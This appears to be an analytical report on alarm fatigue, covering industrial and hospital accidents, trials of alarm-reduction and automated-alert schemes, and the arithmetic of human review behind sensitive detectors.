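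The faulty section would have stood out if someone had counted failures by location. On a typical schedule, more than 800 trains would have crossed it in the four full days between the repair and the crash. The control centre's software could produce reports identifying such patterns from stored data, but the controllers' screens showed each alarm as it occurred. A list of the sections with the most failures might have been more useful than thousands of separate alarms.

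Unlike the controllers, who had too many alarms, the driver of the moving train received none. The NTSB thought she had probably come to trust the automatic system, which had often stopped her train safely behind others. This time the system failed to detect the danger. She applied the emergency brake, but by the time she could see the stationary train it was too late to stop.

In 2023 a fire killed five people at Loafers Lodge, a hostel in Wellington, New Zealand. One survivor said the smoke alarm went off two or three times a week, and that people did not realise at first that this time there was a fire. This is a much clearer example of the cry-wolf effect than the Metro crash, though it depends on one person's account of how others reacted.

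### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed about five hours of trouble that began with a lightning storm. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up until it overflowed into pipes meant for gas. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

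Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the accident. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive number of alarms among the reasons the operators responded less effectively. It also criticises control screens that did not give an overview of the plant.

A flood of alarms can overwhelm even operators who trust them. One fault in a refinery can push many pressures, temperatures and liquid levels past their limits, so most of the alarms in a flood may be true. If the two Milford Haven operators had split the 275 alarms equally and spent ten seconds on each, they would have needed about 23 minutes.

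This danger can be hard to see in average alarm rates. If those 275 alarms had been the only ones in a week, the average would have been one every 37 minutes, which sounds manageable. The Metro's controllers had a steady stream of alarms for years, while a refinery can be quiet for months and then produce more alarms in a few minutes than anyone can read.

Computers made alarm floods more likely. In older control rooms, each alarm needed its own wiring and a place on a panel, so engineers sometimes had to remove one to add another. With computer control, they could add an alarm by typing in a limit. Some habitually set alarms at 20% and 80% of every measurement's range. Each alarm might be reasonable by itself, but nobody had to consider what would happen when hundreds went off together. Later industry standards have tried to correct this.

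Fewer alarms in the last 11 minutes might not have prevented the explosion. HSE also found that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. They had hours to make that decision, and by the time of the alarm flood there may have been little they could do.

### Who decides to disable an alarm

Disabling the alarm at Guam was an organisational decision rather than the act of one irritated employee. Local managers requested the block, a regional office approved it and a technical centre wrote the software. FAA rules allowed staff to inhibit such warnings temporarily if they would "adversely impact operational priorities", but called for a brief written report. The FAA had no record of why it had made the decision at Guam and no fixed date for reviewing it.

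A blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people on 20 April 2010. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told a federal inquiry that the general alarm was set to "inhibited". Sensors could still detect gas or fire and display a warning on the bridge, but the alarm would not sound across the rig unless someone on the bridge activated it. Williams said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

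Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that it had chosen this setting to keep minor local problems from setting off the general alarm, and that this was accepted practice at sea. This reasoning has some merit, since an alarm that wakes everyone on a rig whenever a sensor fails could soon produce a cry-wolf effect. But the setting meant that the general alarm depended on someone on the bridge interpreting the sensors and deciding to sound it during the emergency. The US Coast Guard's 2011 report listed bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the failures on the rig. It is unclear whether an automatic general alarm would have saved any of the 11 who died, since several were working close to the blowout.

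Disabling an alarm also affects more people than ignoring it. If one controller ignores an alert, a colleague may still respond. Once an organisation disables the alarm, it is gone for everyone on every shift, including people who joined later and may not know it ever worked. However, an organisation can find and reverse a setting much more easily than it can change how a person reacts to a sound.

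In hospitals, one staff member can often silence a monitor. In January 2010 an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital after someone had turned off the most urgent alarm on his heart monitor. As his heart slowed over about 20 minutes, less urgent alarms beeped at the nurses' station and messages scrolled across signs in the hallway. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the alarms or seeing the messages. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to his death. The hospital later removed the option to turn off the most urgent alarm.

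### Counts of alarm-related deaths in hospitals

The Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor, published an alert about alarm-related incidents in 2013. Hospitals had reported 98 of them to it between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. In 36 of the incidents, someone had inappropriately turned off an alarm signal, and in 25 the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be. The category is therefore much broader than alarm fatigue, since staff can't become desensitised to alarms they can't hear.

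More than 80% of these incidents were fatal, but this does not mean that most missed alarms kill the patient. Reporting was largely voluntary, and hospitals are far more likely to report a death than a missed alarm that did no lasting harm. Many deaths probably went unreported too.

A larger figure, 566 deaths, comes from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths to which a device may have contributed. A report does not establish that anyone ignored an alarm, or that the alarm had anything to do with the death, although some writers describe the 566 as deaths from ignored alarms. A fault that stopped an alarm from sounding could also lead to a report.

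Some accounts say the 566 deaths occurred from 2005 to 2008, or about 140 a year, while the Joint Commission gave the period as January 2005 to June 2010, or about 100 a year. At the Boston Globe's request, ECRI searched the same database for the longer period and found 216 deaths involving problems with monitor alarms. The totals probably differ because the two searches used different definitions of an alarm-related death.

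Calculating a risk per alarm from these counts would require the total number of alarms. Three Swedish emergency departments alone recorded 396,011 alarms in two months, so a few hundred reported deaths over several years imply that fatal missed alarms are very rare relative to all alarms. This doesn't show that ignoring alarms is safe, because most of the ignored alarms were not about a patient in danger.

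### Why accidents are a poor guide to cause

Investigators often find that people had put up with useless alarms before an accident, but this is weak evidence that the alarms helped cause it. Imagine 1,000 control rooms, 900 with many false alarms and 100 with few. If 1% of each group has an accident, nine of the ten accidents will happen in rooms with many false alarms, even though false alarms made no difference to the risk. Investigators would need to know how common false alarms were in control rooms that had no accident, and they rarely visit those.

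There is also little record of alarms being correctly ignored. Nobody investigates when a nurse ignores 500 false alarms and uses the time to care for other patients, but if she ignores one true alarm and the patient dies, her decision becomes part of an official report. Reading only such reports would give the impression that ignoring alarms is always a mistake.

Hindsight makes this worse, because investigators know which alarm to look for. Controllers on the Washington Metro received thousands of alarms a week, and only a few were about the faulty section, though those few look like an obvious warning now. Investigators can reduce the problem by giving people in a simulator the whole stream of alarms without telling them which one matters. After the Guam crash, FAA staff and NTSB investigators ran a simulation, but it tested only whether the software would have given an alert in time.

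Choosing a case because it ended in disaster also makes its alarms look more useful than they were. At Guam, the blocked system would have given roughly one vital alert for every 16,000 nuisance alerts. If all 192 of the FAA's systems had produced 18 nuisance alerts a day over the same period, and only the Guam crash was preventable, there would have been about one vital alert for every three million nuisance alerts.

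The decision to block the warnings still looks like a bad one. If each check took ten seconds, three million checks would take about 8,300 hours, or four to five years of one controller's work. They would have had a good chance of preventing 228 deaths. This rough calculation assumes that controllers would have kept checking. The accident provides no evidence on whether they would have, because the warnings at the site were off.

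Accident reports provide better evidence about disabled alarms than about ignored ones. Records of software settings and approvals often survive a crash, so investigators can establish which alarms were off, when they were switched off and who authorized it. It is much harder to establish whether someone failed to hear an alarm or heard it and dismissed it, particularly if that person has died.

Investigators can also look for the same setting at places that have not had an accident. After the Guam crash, the FAA sent aircraft to test the altitude warnings at 23 sites. According to the NTSB chronology, on one of these flights the FAA found a blocked area at Florence, South Carolina, that it had not known about.

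## Trials of ways to restore the response to alarms

Hospitals, refineries and software companies have tried to restore the response to alarms without switching them off, which would also remove the warnings. Reducing the number of alarms should help with overload and habituation, while making them more accurate or informative should help with learned discounting. Organisations can also give people less freedom to ignore an alarm, by requiring a response or having the alert summon help directly.

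### Wider limits, short delays and better signals

Paine and colleagues reviewed eight projects that tried to reduce alarms from hospital monitors. Each took place in a single hospital, and five combined several changes, so their results can't show which change worked. The reviewers assessed how much each project reduced alarms, but not whether nurses then answered the remaining ones faster.

The table shows three of these projects and the Iranian training project from *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. That paper also summarises the electrode study.

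| Change | Effect on alarms | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Lower blood-oxygen limit (85%, not 90%) | 61% fewer | More episodes of true low oxygen |
| Monitoring for all high-risk patients, with wide limits and delays | About four per patient per day (no earlier figure) | Fewer rescues and transfers to intensive care |
| New heart-monitor electrodes every day | 44% fewer in one unit, 47% in another | Number of high-priority alarms unchanged |
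| Alarm manual and training for nurses | 25% fewer, with 54% fewer false alarms | Nurses responded to 62% of alarms, up from 43% |

The result for the oxygen limit comes from a randomised trial in a recovery room, and it shows how suppressing alarms can do harm. When an alarm sounds at 88% oxygen, some patients probably recover because a nurse responds and wakes them or gives them oxygen. Their quick recovery may then make the alarm look like a nuisance. With a limit of 85%, the nurse comes later or not at all.

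With a delay, the monitor sounds an alarm only if a reading stays beyond the limit for a set time. In the Dutch newborn unit, where the median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, a 15-second delay would have removed more than half of those alarms. Researchers estimated from the recovery-room trial's data that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms about as much as the lower limit did. The delay would also have slowed detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

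The second project in the table had good results for patients, but it also extended monitoring to more of them, which could explain the improvement by itself. Another project took low-risk patients off monitors sooner, among other changes, and reported no missed emergencies, but such emergencies are rare enough that a single project could easily avoid missing any by luck.

Changing electrodes is safer than changing alarm limits because it gives the monitor a better signal. In signal detection terms, it increases d′ instead of moving the threshold, so it can reduce false alarms without adding misses.

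The Iranian project is unusual because it measured how nurses responded. Researchers watched an intensive care unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours after. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, while other alarms rose from 142 to 267. If all the other alarms were true, the PPV rose from 20% to 51%.

Nurses may have answered a larger share of alarms in the second period because they trusted the alarms more. But the number they answered rose only from 299 to 324. They may have had time for only about three responses an hour in both periods, in which case the share rose because there were fewer alarms. True alarms also nearly doubled, which is odd in a project meant to reduce alarms. The patients may have been sicker in the second period, or the observers may have judged alarms differently. There was no comparison unit, so it is impossible to tell.

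### Alarm reviews in industry

Refineries and chemical plants have standards for how many alarms one operator should receive. In 1999, five years after the Milford Haven explosion, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published a guide, EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2.

Both documents treat about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. In ISA-18.2, this is roughly 150 alarms a day for each operator, and the most an operator can manage is about 300. The standard defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that floods take up less than about 1% of the time. If the two operators at Milford Haven had split their 275 alarms equally, each would have received alarms at more than 12 times the flood threshold. One adult in intensive care sets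 off about 820 alarms a day, over five times the acceptable number for one operator.

To reach these targets, a team reviews every alarm in the plant and records what could cause it, what would happen if nobody responded, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. A signal that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm. The team also ranks the remaining alarms so that only about 5% have the highest priority. The review forces engineers to justify each alarm, which they had little reason to do once computers made alarms almost free to add.

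The targets cover only the number of alarms. A plant could meet them by removing useful alarms and keeping useless ones, and its operators would then have more time but no more reason to trust the alarms. The review is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the team foreseeing which faults matter. The review would also be harder to apply in hospitals, because the right response to a fast heartbeat depends on the patient.

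### Filtering alerts by machine

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that filters alerts about faults in a large internet company's cloud systems. More than 70% of those systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some produced tens of thousands a day when nothing had failed.

The program discards alerts that are present nearly all the time, since these can't help an engineer tell a failure from normal operation. To identify them, its designers added an imaginary alert that sounds every minute. The program learns which alerts tend to occur together and discards any that resemble the imaginary one too closely.

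In tests on four systems, it removed 93.8% to 95.5% of alerts. Keeping only the alerts already labelled as severe removed about 84% to 85%, so some of this reduction was easy to achieve. The company's gaming system had 2.85 million alerts and 138 recorded incidents in nine days, so a 95% cut would still leave about 1,000 alerts per incident.

The program kept more of the critical alerts than two competing filters did. But the researchers used engineers' incident reports to decide which alerts were critical, so if nobody had noticed a failure, any alert about it counted as noise and discarding it counted as correct. The main tests measured the number and accuracy of alerts, not how quickly engineers responded to those that remained.

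The project also used a language model to propose changes to the alert rules, such as raising thresholds or silencing alerts during scheduled maintenance. Each new rule had to preserve every critical alert in past data, but engineers still accepted only 375 of 1,174 proposals (32%). In one system, they accepted 80% of proposals to remove duplicate rules but only 28% of proposals to merge similar ones. Their caution makes sense, because a test on past failures can't show whether a rule will detect a new kind of failure. If the rule missed one, no alert would reveal the mistake, as with exclusions in security rules.

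Some hospitals suppress repeated alerts with a simpler rule. A team at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) built a system that pages staff when a patient is at high risk of getting worse, then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. This limits repetition, but staff get no second page if the patient gets much worse during that time.

### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

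A likelihood alarm indicates how strong the evidence of danger is instead of giving the same signal every time. For example, a red light might mean that danger is probable and an amber light that it is only possible.

With its threshold in the middle, the detector with a d′ of 4.65 gives about 10,100 alarms in a million cases, and 99 of them are true. The alarms that would also pass the high threshold could be shown in red, and the rest in amber.

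| Light | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 91 | 456 | 17% |
| Amber | 8 | 9,543 | 0.08% |
| Both together | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |

The two colours call for different responses, even though the detector is no more accurate than before. If an unanswered true alarm is 100 times as bad as a needless response, an alarm is worth answering when its PPV is above about 1%. People should answer every red light and ignore the amber ones unless checking them takes very little effort. With a single colour, they would have to treat all 10,098 alarms alike.

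In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had participants do a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a particular condition. An automated monitor indicated how likely the condition was, using either colour or synthetic speech. The displays helped participants divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily increasing the attention required.

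Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones. People with likelihood alarms reported more trust, complied with more alarms and did better at both the alarm task and the other task. When participants could check alarms against other information, they did better at the alarm task with either system, but checking hurt their other work only with ordinary alarms. This is what the calculation would predict, since people who know which alarms are doubtful can check only those.

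However, Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage for three-level alerts over two-level ones in their cockpit experiments. Over half of the alarms in those experiments were true, so there was less to gain from separating true alarms from false ones.

Likelihood alarms can also lead people to miss real dangers. In the example, someone who learns to ignore amber lights will miss eight. Ignoring them is worthwhile if misses and needless responses are as harmful as the example assumes, but not if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless response. An organisation that uses amber lights should therefore decide in advance how people should respond to them.

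### Changing what people expect

People can also keep distrusting an alarm after the false alarms stop, as some drivers did in Chugh and Caird's experiment. Improving an alarm may therefore take time to change how people respond, unless they learn that it has improved.

Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995), in *Reversal of the Cry-Wolf Effect*, studied two ways of getting people to answer more alarms without making the alarms more accurate: making the alarms seem more urgent, and letting people hear that the alarms were more reliable. The experiment suggests that people's responses depend on hearsay as well as their own experience. If so, a colleague who tells a new nurse that the monitors are always wrong may weaken her response before she has heard many alarms.

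If the claim of better reliability is untrue, the improvement is unlikely to last. People who find out whether each alarm was true will learn the real PPV, and may stop believing the person who misled them. Making every alarm sound urgent has a similar problem, because people can no longer use urgency to judge which alarms matter most. Even a lasting increase in responses can be harmful if the alarms were not worth answering.

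An honest approach is to tell people the alarms' current PPV and announce when it changes. If the PPV is low, though, people may ignore nearly all alarms, as many students in the chemical plant experiment did. This approach therefore helps most when alarms are true more often than people think.

### Alerts that summon help directly

An organisation can require a response to every alarm, as airlines do for collision warnings. But pilots often disregard these warnings or respond too weakly, even though they receive very few. Such a rule is even harder to follow when alarms are frequent, because it gives people no extra time to answer them. People may then comply only in form, for example by acknowledging an alarm without investigating it.

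Another approach is to bypass the person who might ignore the alert. Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards whose condition worsens. Usually a nurse or doctor has to call the team. In a 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, Nahass and colleagues examined a system that alerts the team automatically at 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey.

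The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score built into their records software. The score combines 31 measurements and updates every 15 minutes, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). If it passes 60, the software sends an alert to the rapid response team's phones. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that staff first adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive, then chose to send them to the team rather than to the bedside nurse or attending doctor.

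Two earlier studies tested similar ideas. Na, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, studied a Seoul hospital where a high score based on vital signs triggered an automatic call to the medical emergency team. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital. All three studies compared patients treated before the change with those treated after it.

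| Study | Use of the team, before and after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahass and colleagues | 25.3% and 37.5% of high-risk stays | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Na and colleagues | 639 and 957 high-scoring patients | 38.5% | 27.2% |
| Subbe and colleagues | 405 and 524 notifications | 8.1% | 6.5% |

The Seoul results show how misleading such a comparison can be. The study included only patients whom the team had seen. After the software began calling the team, it saw more patients who needed little help, and the share who received only advice rose from 13% to 38%. Adding such patients lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves. The two periods were about equally long, with 218 deaths in the first and 231 in the second. Automatic calls may still have saved lives, because the team also saw patients sooner, after a median of 34 minutes instead of 60. Subbe and colleagues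 avoided this problem by counting every patient admitted to the wards.

Nahass and colleagues studied far more high-risk patients (23,132) and included them whether or not the team saw them. But the odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so some of the drop came from a difference in the patients. The adjustment can account only for differences that the hospitals recorded.

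The automatic alerts were also only one part of the programme. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers credited staff education, greater awareness, alerts in patients' records and automatic notifications together. An 18% fall in the odds would reduce deaths from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 percentage points, while use of the team rose by 12.2 points. If the additional team visits accounted for the whole effect, about one in four would have had to save a life. This seems too many, though the team may also have saved patients by reaching them earlier.

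The study therefore supports the programme as a whole more than the automatic call alone. The automatic alert still left some discretion, since most high-risk stays had no recorded team activation after the change.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated the same Epic score with a stronger design. Nurses and doctors at one hospital received an alert when a patient's score passed a threshold. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should be almost as ill but did not set off an alert. They found that, among 9,938 patients, the alerts reduced the risk of a team activation, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The result strictly applies only to patients near the threshold.

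This study counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, while in New Jersey more calls were part of the treatment. Both can be right, because the team may not be needed if ward staff treat a patient early, but calling it sooner should help if they don't. The number of team calls is therefore a poor measure of whether an alert works.

### What randomised trials of alerts found

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' alerts reach staff, so changes over time affect both groups equally. The results can differ greatly from those of non-randomised studies. For alerts about acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function), *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. Three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm.

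In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) tested alerts sent to a rapid response team. A program generated alerts for 571 patients on eight wards at a hospital in St Louis, and either sent them to the team or kept them hidden. The share of patients transferred to intensive care was almost the same with alerts (17.8%) as without (18.2%), and the alerts did not reduce deaths. Patients whose alerts reached the team had slightly shorter hospital stays.

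This is consistent with the New Jersey result, because a trial with so few patients could easily have missed an 18% fall in the odds of either outcome. The trial provides some reassurance about the risk that automatic calls might lead ward staff to stop calling the team themselves. Staff called it for 19.9% of patients with alerts and 16.5% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

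Automatic calls can also shift alarm fatigue from ward staff to the response team. *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts* discusses a different study of automatic alerts, in which the PPV was 15.2% for transfer to intensive care and 10.4% for death. At 15.2%, a team would receive five or six alerts about patients who were not transferred for each one about a patient who was. The team might still help some of those patients, but over several years it could also learn to discount the alerts.

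*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger trial, with 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients whose clinicians received an alert had worsening kidney injury, received dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others, so the alerts did not lead to better results. Clinicians with alerts ordered slightly more tests and recorded the condition more often, so they had not all ignored the alerts.

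According to Physician's Weekly, 15.6% of patients with alerts died at two non-teaching hospitals, compared with 8.6% of those without. The difference appeared in two of six hospitals, so it could be a coincidence, and it is unclear how the alerts would have caused it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that extra alerts are harmless.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of kidney alerts, six of them randomised. It found no significant difference in deaths, but patients with alerts were 16% more likely to receive dialysis. The alerts seemed to prevent some kidney injuries from getting worse when they came with advice on treatment, but not on their own. One of the 13 studies, described in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022), was a randomised trial of alerts about patients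 taking drugs that can harm the kidneys. The alerts led clinicians to stop more of those drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup of patients. Clinicians can act on such an alert at once, without having to work out what to do from a diagnosis alone.

Other randomised trials have found that alerts save lives. One, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, tested a program that estimates patients' risk from what nurses enter in their records. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the program, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of a program that reads heart tracings and warns doctors about patients at high risk of death. Among 15,965 hospital patients, significantly fewer died within 90 days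 when doctors received the warnings.

Both of these programs may have given staff new information, whereas a kidney alert usually reports a change in a blood test that the doctor can already see. That could explain part of the difference in the trials' results, though the trials also covered different illnesses and hospitals.

All of these randomised trials compared alerts with no alerts or with ordinary care, so they tested whether alerts are useful but not whether a remedy restores people's response to them. A trial of automatic calls would have to send the same alerts to ward nurses for some patients and straight to the team for others, then compare deaths, response times and wasted visits. It would also have to last long enough for the team to grow tired of the alerts.

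## The arithmetic of putting human checks behind a sensitive detector

If a flag can lead to something serious, such as a police search or an emergency shutdown, an organisation may require one or more people to confirm it before anyone acts. Each reviewer can stop a false flag but can also dismiss a true one. A more sensitive detector flags more real dangers, but people may act on fewer of them if the extra false flags lead reviewers to dismiss more true ones.

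### How the losses multiply

Let h be the detector's hit rate and r₁ the share of true flags that the first reviewer passes on. If a second reviewer also has to confirm, r₂ is the share of the remaining true flags that the second reviewer passes on. When every reviewer must confirm, the share of real dangers that people act on is:

h × r₁ × r₂ × …

If three reviewers check flags in sequence and each forwards 90% of the true flags they see, about 73% will get past all three. Even if the detector caught every danger, more than a quarter would go without action.

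Suppose that 100 of 100,000 cases are dangerous and an organisation can choose between two detectors.

| | Strict detector | Sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| True flags | 80 | 95 |
| False flags | 100 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are true (PPV) | 44% | 4.5% |

The two detectors are about equally good at telling danger from safety (d′ of 3.9 and 3.7) and differ mainly in their thresholds. If the sensitive detector flags everything the strict one does, it adds 1,913 flags, of which 15 are true.

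With the strict detector and one reviewer who passes on 90% of true flags, people act on 72 dangers. The sensitive detector beats this only if its reviewer passes on more than 72 of 95 true flags, or about 76%. To filter out the extra false flags, the organisation might add a second reviewer who checks what the first passes on. Each reviewer would then have to pass on more than 87% of the true flags they see, because 87% of 87% is about 76%.

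If the strict detector also had two reviewers who each passed on 90%, people would act on only 65 dangers. The sensitive detector would then do better if each of its two reviewers passed on more than about 83%. The choice between the detectors therefore depends on how far r falls when the PPV drops from 44% to 4.5%.

A reviewer can lose a true flag by dismissing it unchecked or by misjudging it after a check. Manzey and colleagues describe these two stages of decision, in which a person first decides whether an alarm is worth checking and then, after a check, decides how to respond. A reviewer who checks 80% of flags, dismisses the rest and recognises 95% of the true ones among those checked has an r of 76%. That is barely enough for the sensitive detector to match the strict one, even though the reviewer rarely misjudges a flag they have checked.

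### Reviewers who see only the flag

Reviewers who have no information beyond the flag will, on average, discard the same share of true flags as false ones.

Suppose that 100 of 400 flags are true, a PPV of 25%, and that two reviewers must confirm each flag. Both reviewers match their response rate to the PPV. The first confirms 100 flags, of which about 25 are true. The PPV is still 25%, so the second confirms 25 of those 100, of which about six are true. People therefore act on about 6% of the true flags and 6% of the false ones, the same result as choosing flags at random.

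Matching does more damage when the detector is sensitive. With one matching reviewer, people would act on about 36 dangers flagged by the strict detector and 4 flagged by the sensitive one. With two, those numbers would fall to about 16 and, on average, fewer than one.

The second reviewer may not match in this way. Someone who takes a colleague's approval as evidence might pass on most of the flags they receive, so more true flags would get through. False flags would get through at the same rate as true ones, though, because the colleague's approval was not based on any evidence.

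### What separate evidence adds

A reviewer who can look at other evidence, such as a patient's condition or the contents of a bag, can remove a larger share of false flags than of true ones. How much this helps depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose the reviewer's own evidence has a d′ of 2 and is unrelated to the detector's errors. If the reviewer passes on 90% of true flags, they will also pass on about 24% of false ones. With the sensitive detector, people would then act on about 86 dangers and 472 false flags, so the PPV would rise from 4.5% to 15%.

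The organisation could do slightly better than this without the reviewer, by raising the sensitive detector's threshold. If the threshold were set so that the detector flagged only 86 dangers, there would be about 410 false flags.

The reviewer adds so little partly because a flag doesn't show how strong the detector's evidence was. A reviewer who saw the detector's score for each flag, and weighed it perfectly against their own evidence, could pass on the same 86 dangers with fewer than 100 false flags. They would need stronger evidence to dismiss a high-scoring flag than a low-scoring one.

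Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best performance that a person and a yes-or-no aid can achieve together. In their model, the person sees every case, including those the aid does not flag. If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, the best possible combined d′ is about 1.3. If dangerous and safe cases are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, this would raise the share of correct decisions from 69% to 74%. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, the best combined d′ is 2.06, barely better than the aid alone. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good.

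People may not achieve even these gains. Meyer and Kuchar reviewed experiments in which participants gave too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. Results get worse when a person often overrules a better detector or defers to a worse one. The model also leaves out workload and assumes that the person's evidence and the aid's are unrelated. In practice they often overlap, which further reduces the possible benefit.

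Review can still be useful. In the chemical plant experiments, opening the image showed for certain whether a container was faulty, and a reviewer with a check like that could remove every false flag and keep every true one. A phone call to the owner of a suspicious account may be nearly as reliable, but a second look at the image the detector has already analysed probably won't be.

### When there are more flags than time

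At two minutes per flag, the strict detector's 180 flags take 6 hours to review, and the sensitive detector's 2,093 take about 70 hours. Suppose staff have 20 hours, enough to review 600 flags, and no one acts on an unreviewed flag. If they choose from the sensitive detector's flags at random, they will see about 27 of its 95 true flags and pass about 25 of them on for action. To pass on 72 dangers, as they would with the strict detector, they would have to review 84% of the sensitive detector's flags, which would take about 59 hours.

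The result reverses if the system acts automatically on any flag that nobody has reviewed. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) makes this assumption in its model of a security operations centre. In the model, three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. An analyst lets through 90% of the true flags they review and 5% of the false ones. The last column of the table shows the same model's results if the system instead took no action on unreviewed flags.

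| Share of flags reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on | Attacks acted on if unreviewed flags lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% | 11% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% | 22% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% | 88.5% |

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full human review is not the best policy for detecting attacks, and that the best amount of review lies between none and all. Their model supports the first conclusion, because analysts discard a tenth of the true flags they see, so any review reduces the number of attacks acted on. It does not support the second. Each additional flag reviewed has the same average effect, so if losses simply add up, the best policy is to review every flag or none. Leaving aside the analysts' time, reviewing every flag is better unless a missed attack is more than about 68 times as bad as acting on a harmless event. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge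 that their result depends on automatic action being fully reliable, and that reviewing the highest-priority flags first would generally work better than choosing at random.

Another option is to have people review only the doubtful cases. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, propose two thresholds. The system accepts cases above the upper threshold and rejects cases below the lower one, and people review those in between. In their simulations, more review brings very little benefit beyond a certain point.

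With the strict and sensitive settings as the two thresholds, the system would act at once on the 180 strongest flags and send the other 1,913 to reviewers. If the reviewers had a d′ of 2 and enough time, people and system together would act on about 94 dangers, compared with 86 if reviewers checked every flag, because no reviewer could discard the clearest ones. They would also act on about 550 false flags instead of 472. Using two thresholds would save only six of the 70 hours of review, and it is no use where the purpose of review is to prevent automatic action.

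### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Multiplying r₁ by r₂ assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Ausvet's *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, a calculator for animal health tests, makes the same assumption. If both tests must be positive, the combined hit rate is the product of the two hit rates. If one positive is enough, a danger is missed only when both tests miss it, so two tests that each catch 90% of dangers together catch 99%.

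But two reviewers with the same training looking at the same screen will tend to misjudge the same cases. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, worked out the consequences for pairs of blood tests. Accepting either positive result catches fewer sick animals than the simple formula predicts if the tests tend to miss the same ones. Requiring both to be positive also removes fewer false positives than predicted if the tests tend to give them for the same healthy animals.

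The nuclear industry commonly expresses such dependence with a method called THERP. If one action has failed, the method puts the chance that a second also fails between its usual value and certainty. At 50% dependence, which THERP calls "high", the chance is halfway between the two. A reviewer who usually discards 10% of true flags would then discard 55% of those that a colleague had wrongly discarded.

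The table applies this to the sensitive detector, with two reviewers who each forward 90% of true flags and 24% of false ones. With only one reviewer, people would act on 86 dangers and 472 false flags.

| Reviewers' errors | Both must confirm | Either can escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 77 dangers, 112 false flags | 94 dangers, 833 false flags |
| 50% dependent | 81 dangers, 292 false flags | 90 dangers, 652 false flags |
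| Completely dependent | 86 dangers, 472 false flags | 86 dangers, 472 false flags |

As the reviewers' errors become more alike, the results of both rules move closer to those of a single reviewer. When both reviewers must confirm a flag, the second then discards fewer of the true flags that the first passed on. But the second reviewer is there to remove false flags, and at 50% dependence more than twice as many get through as would if the errors were independent.

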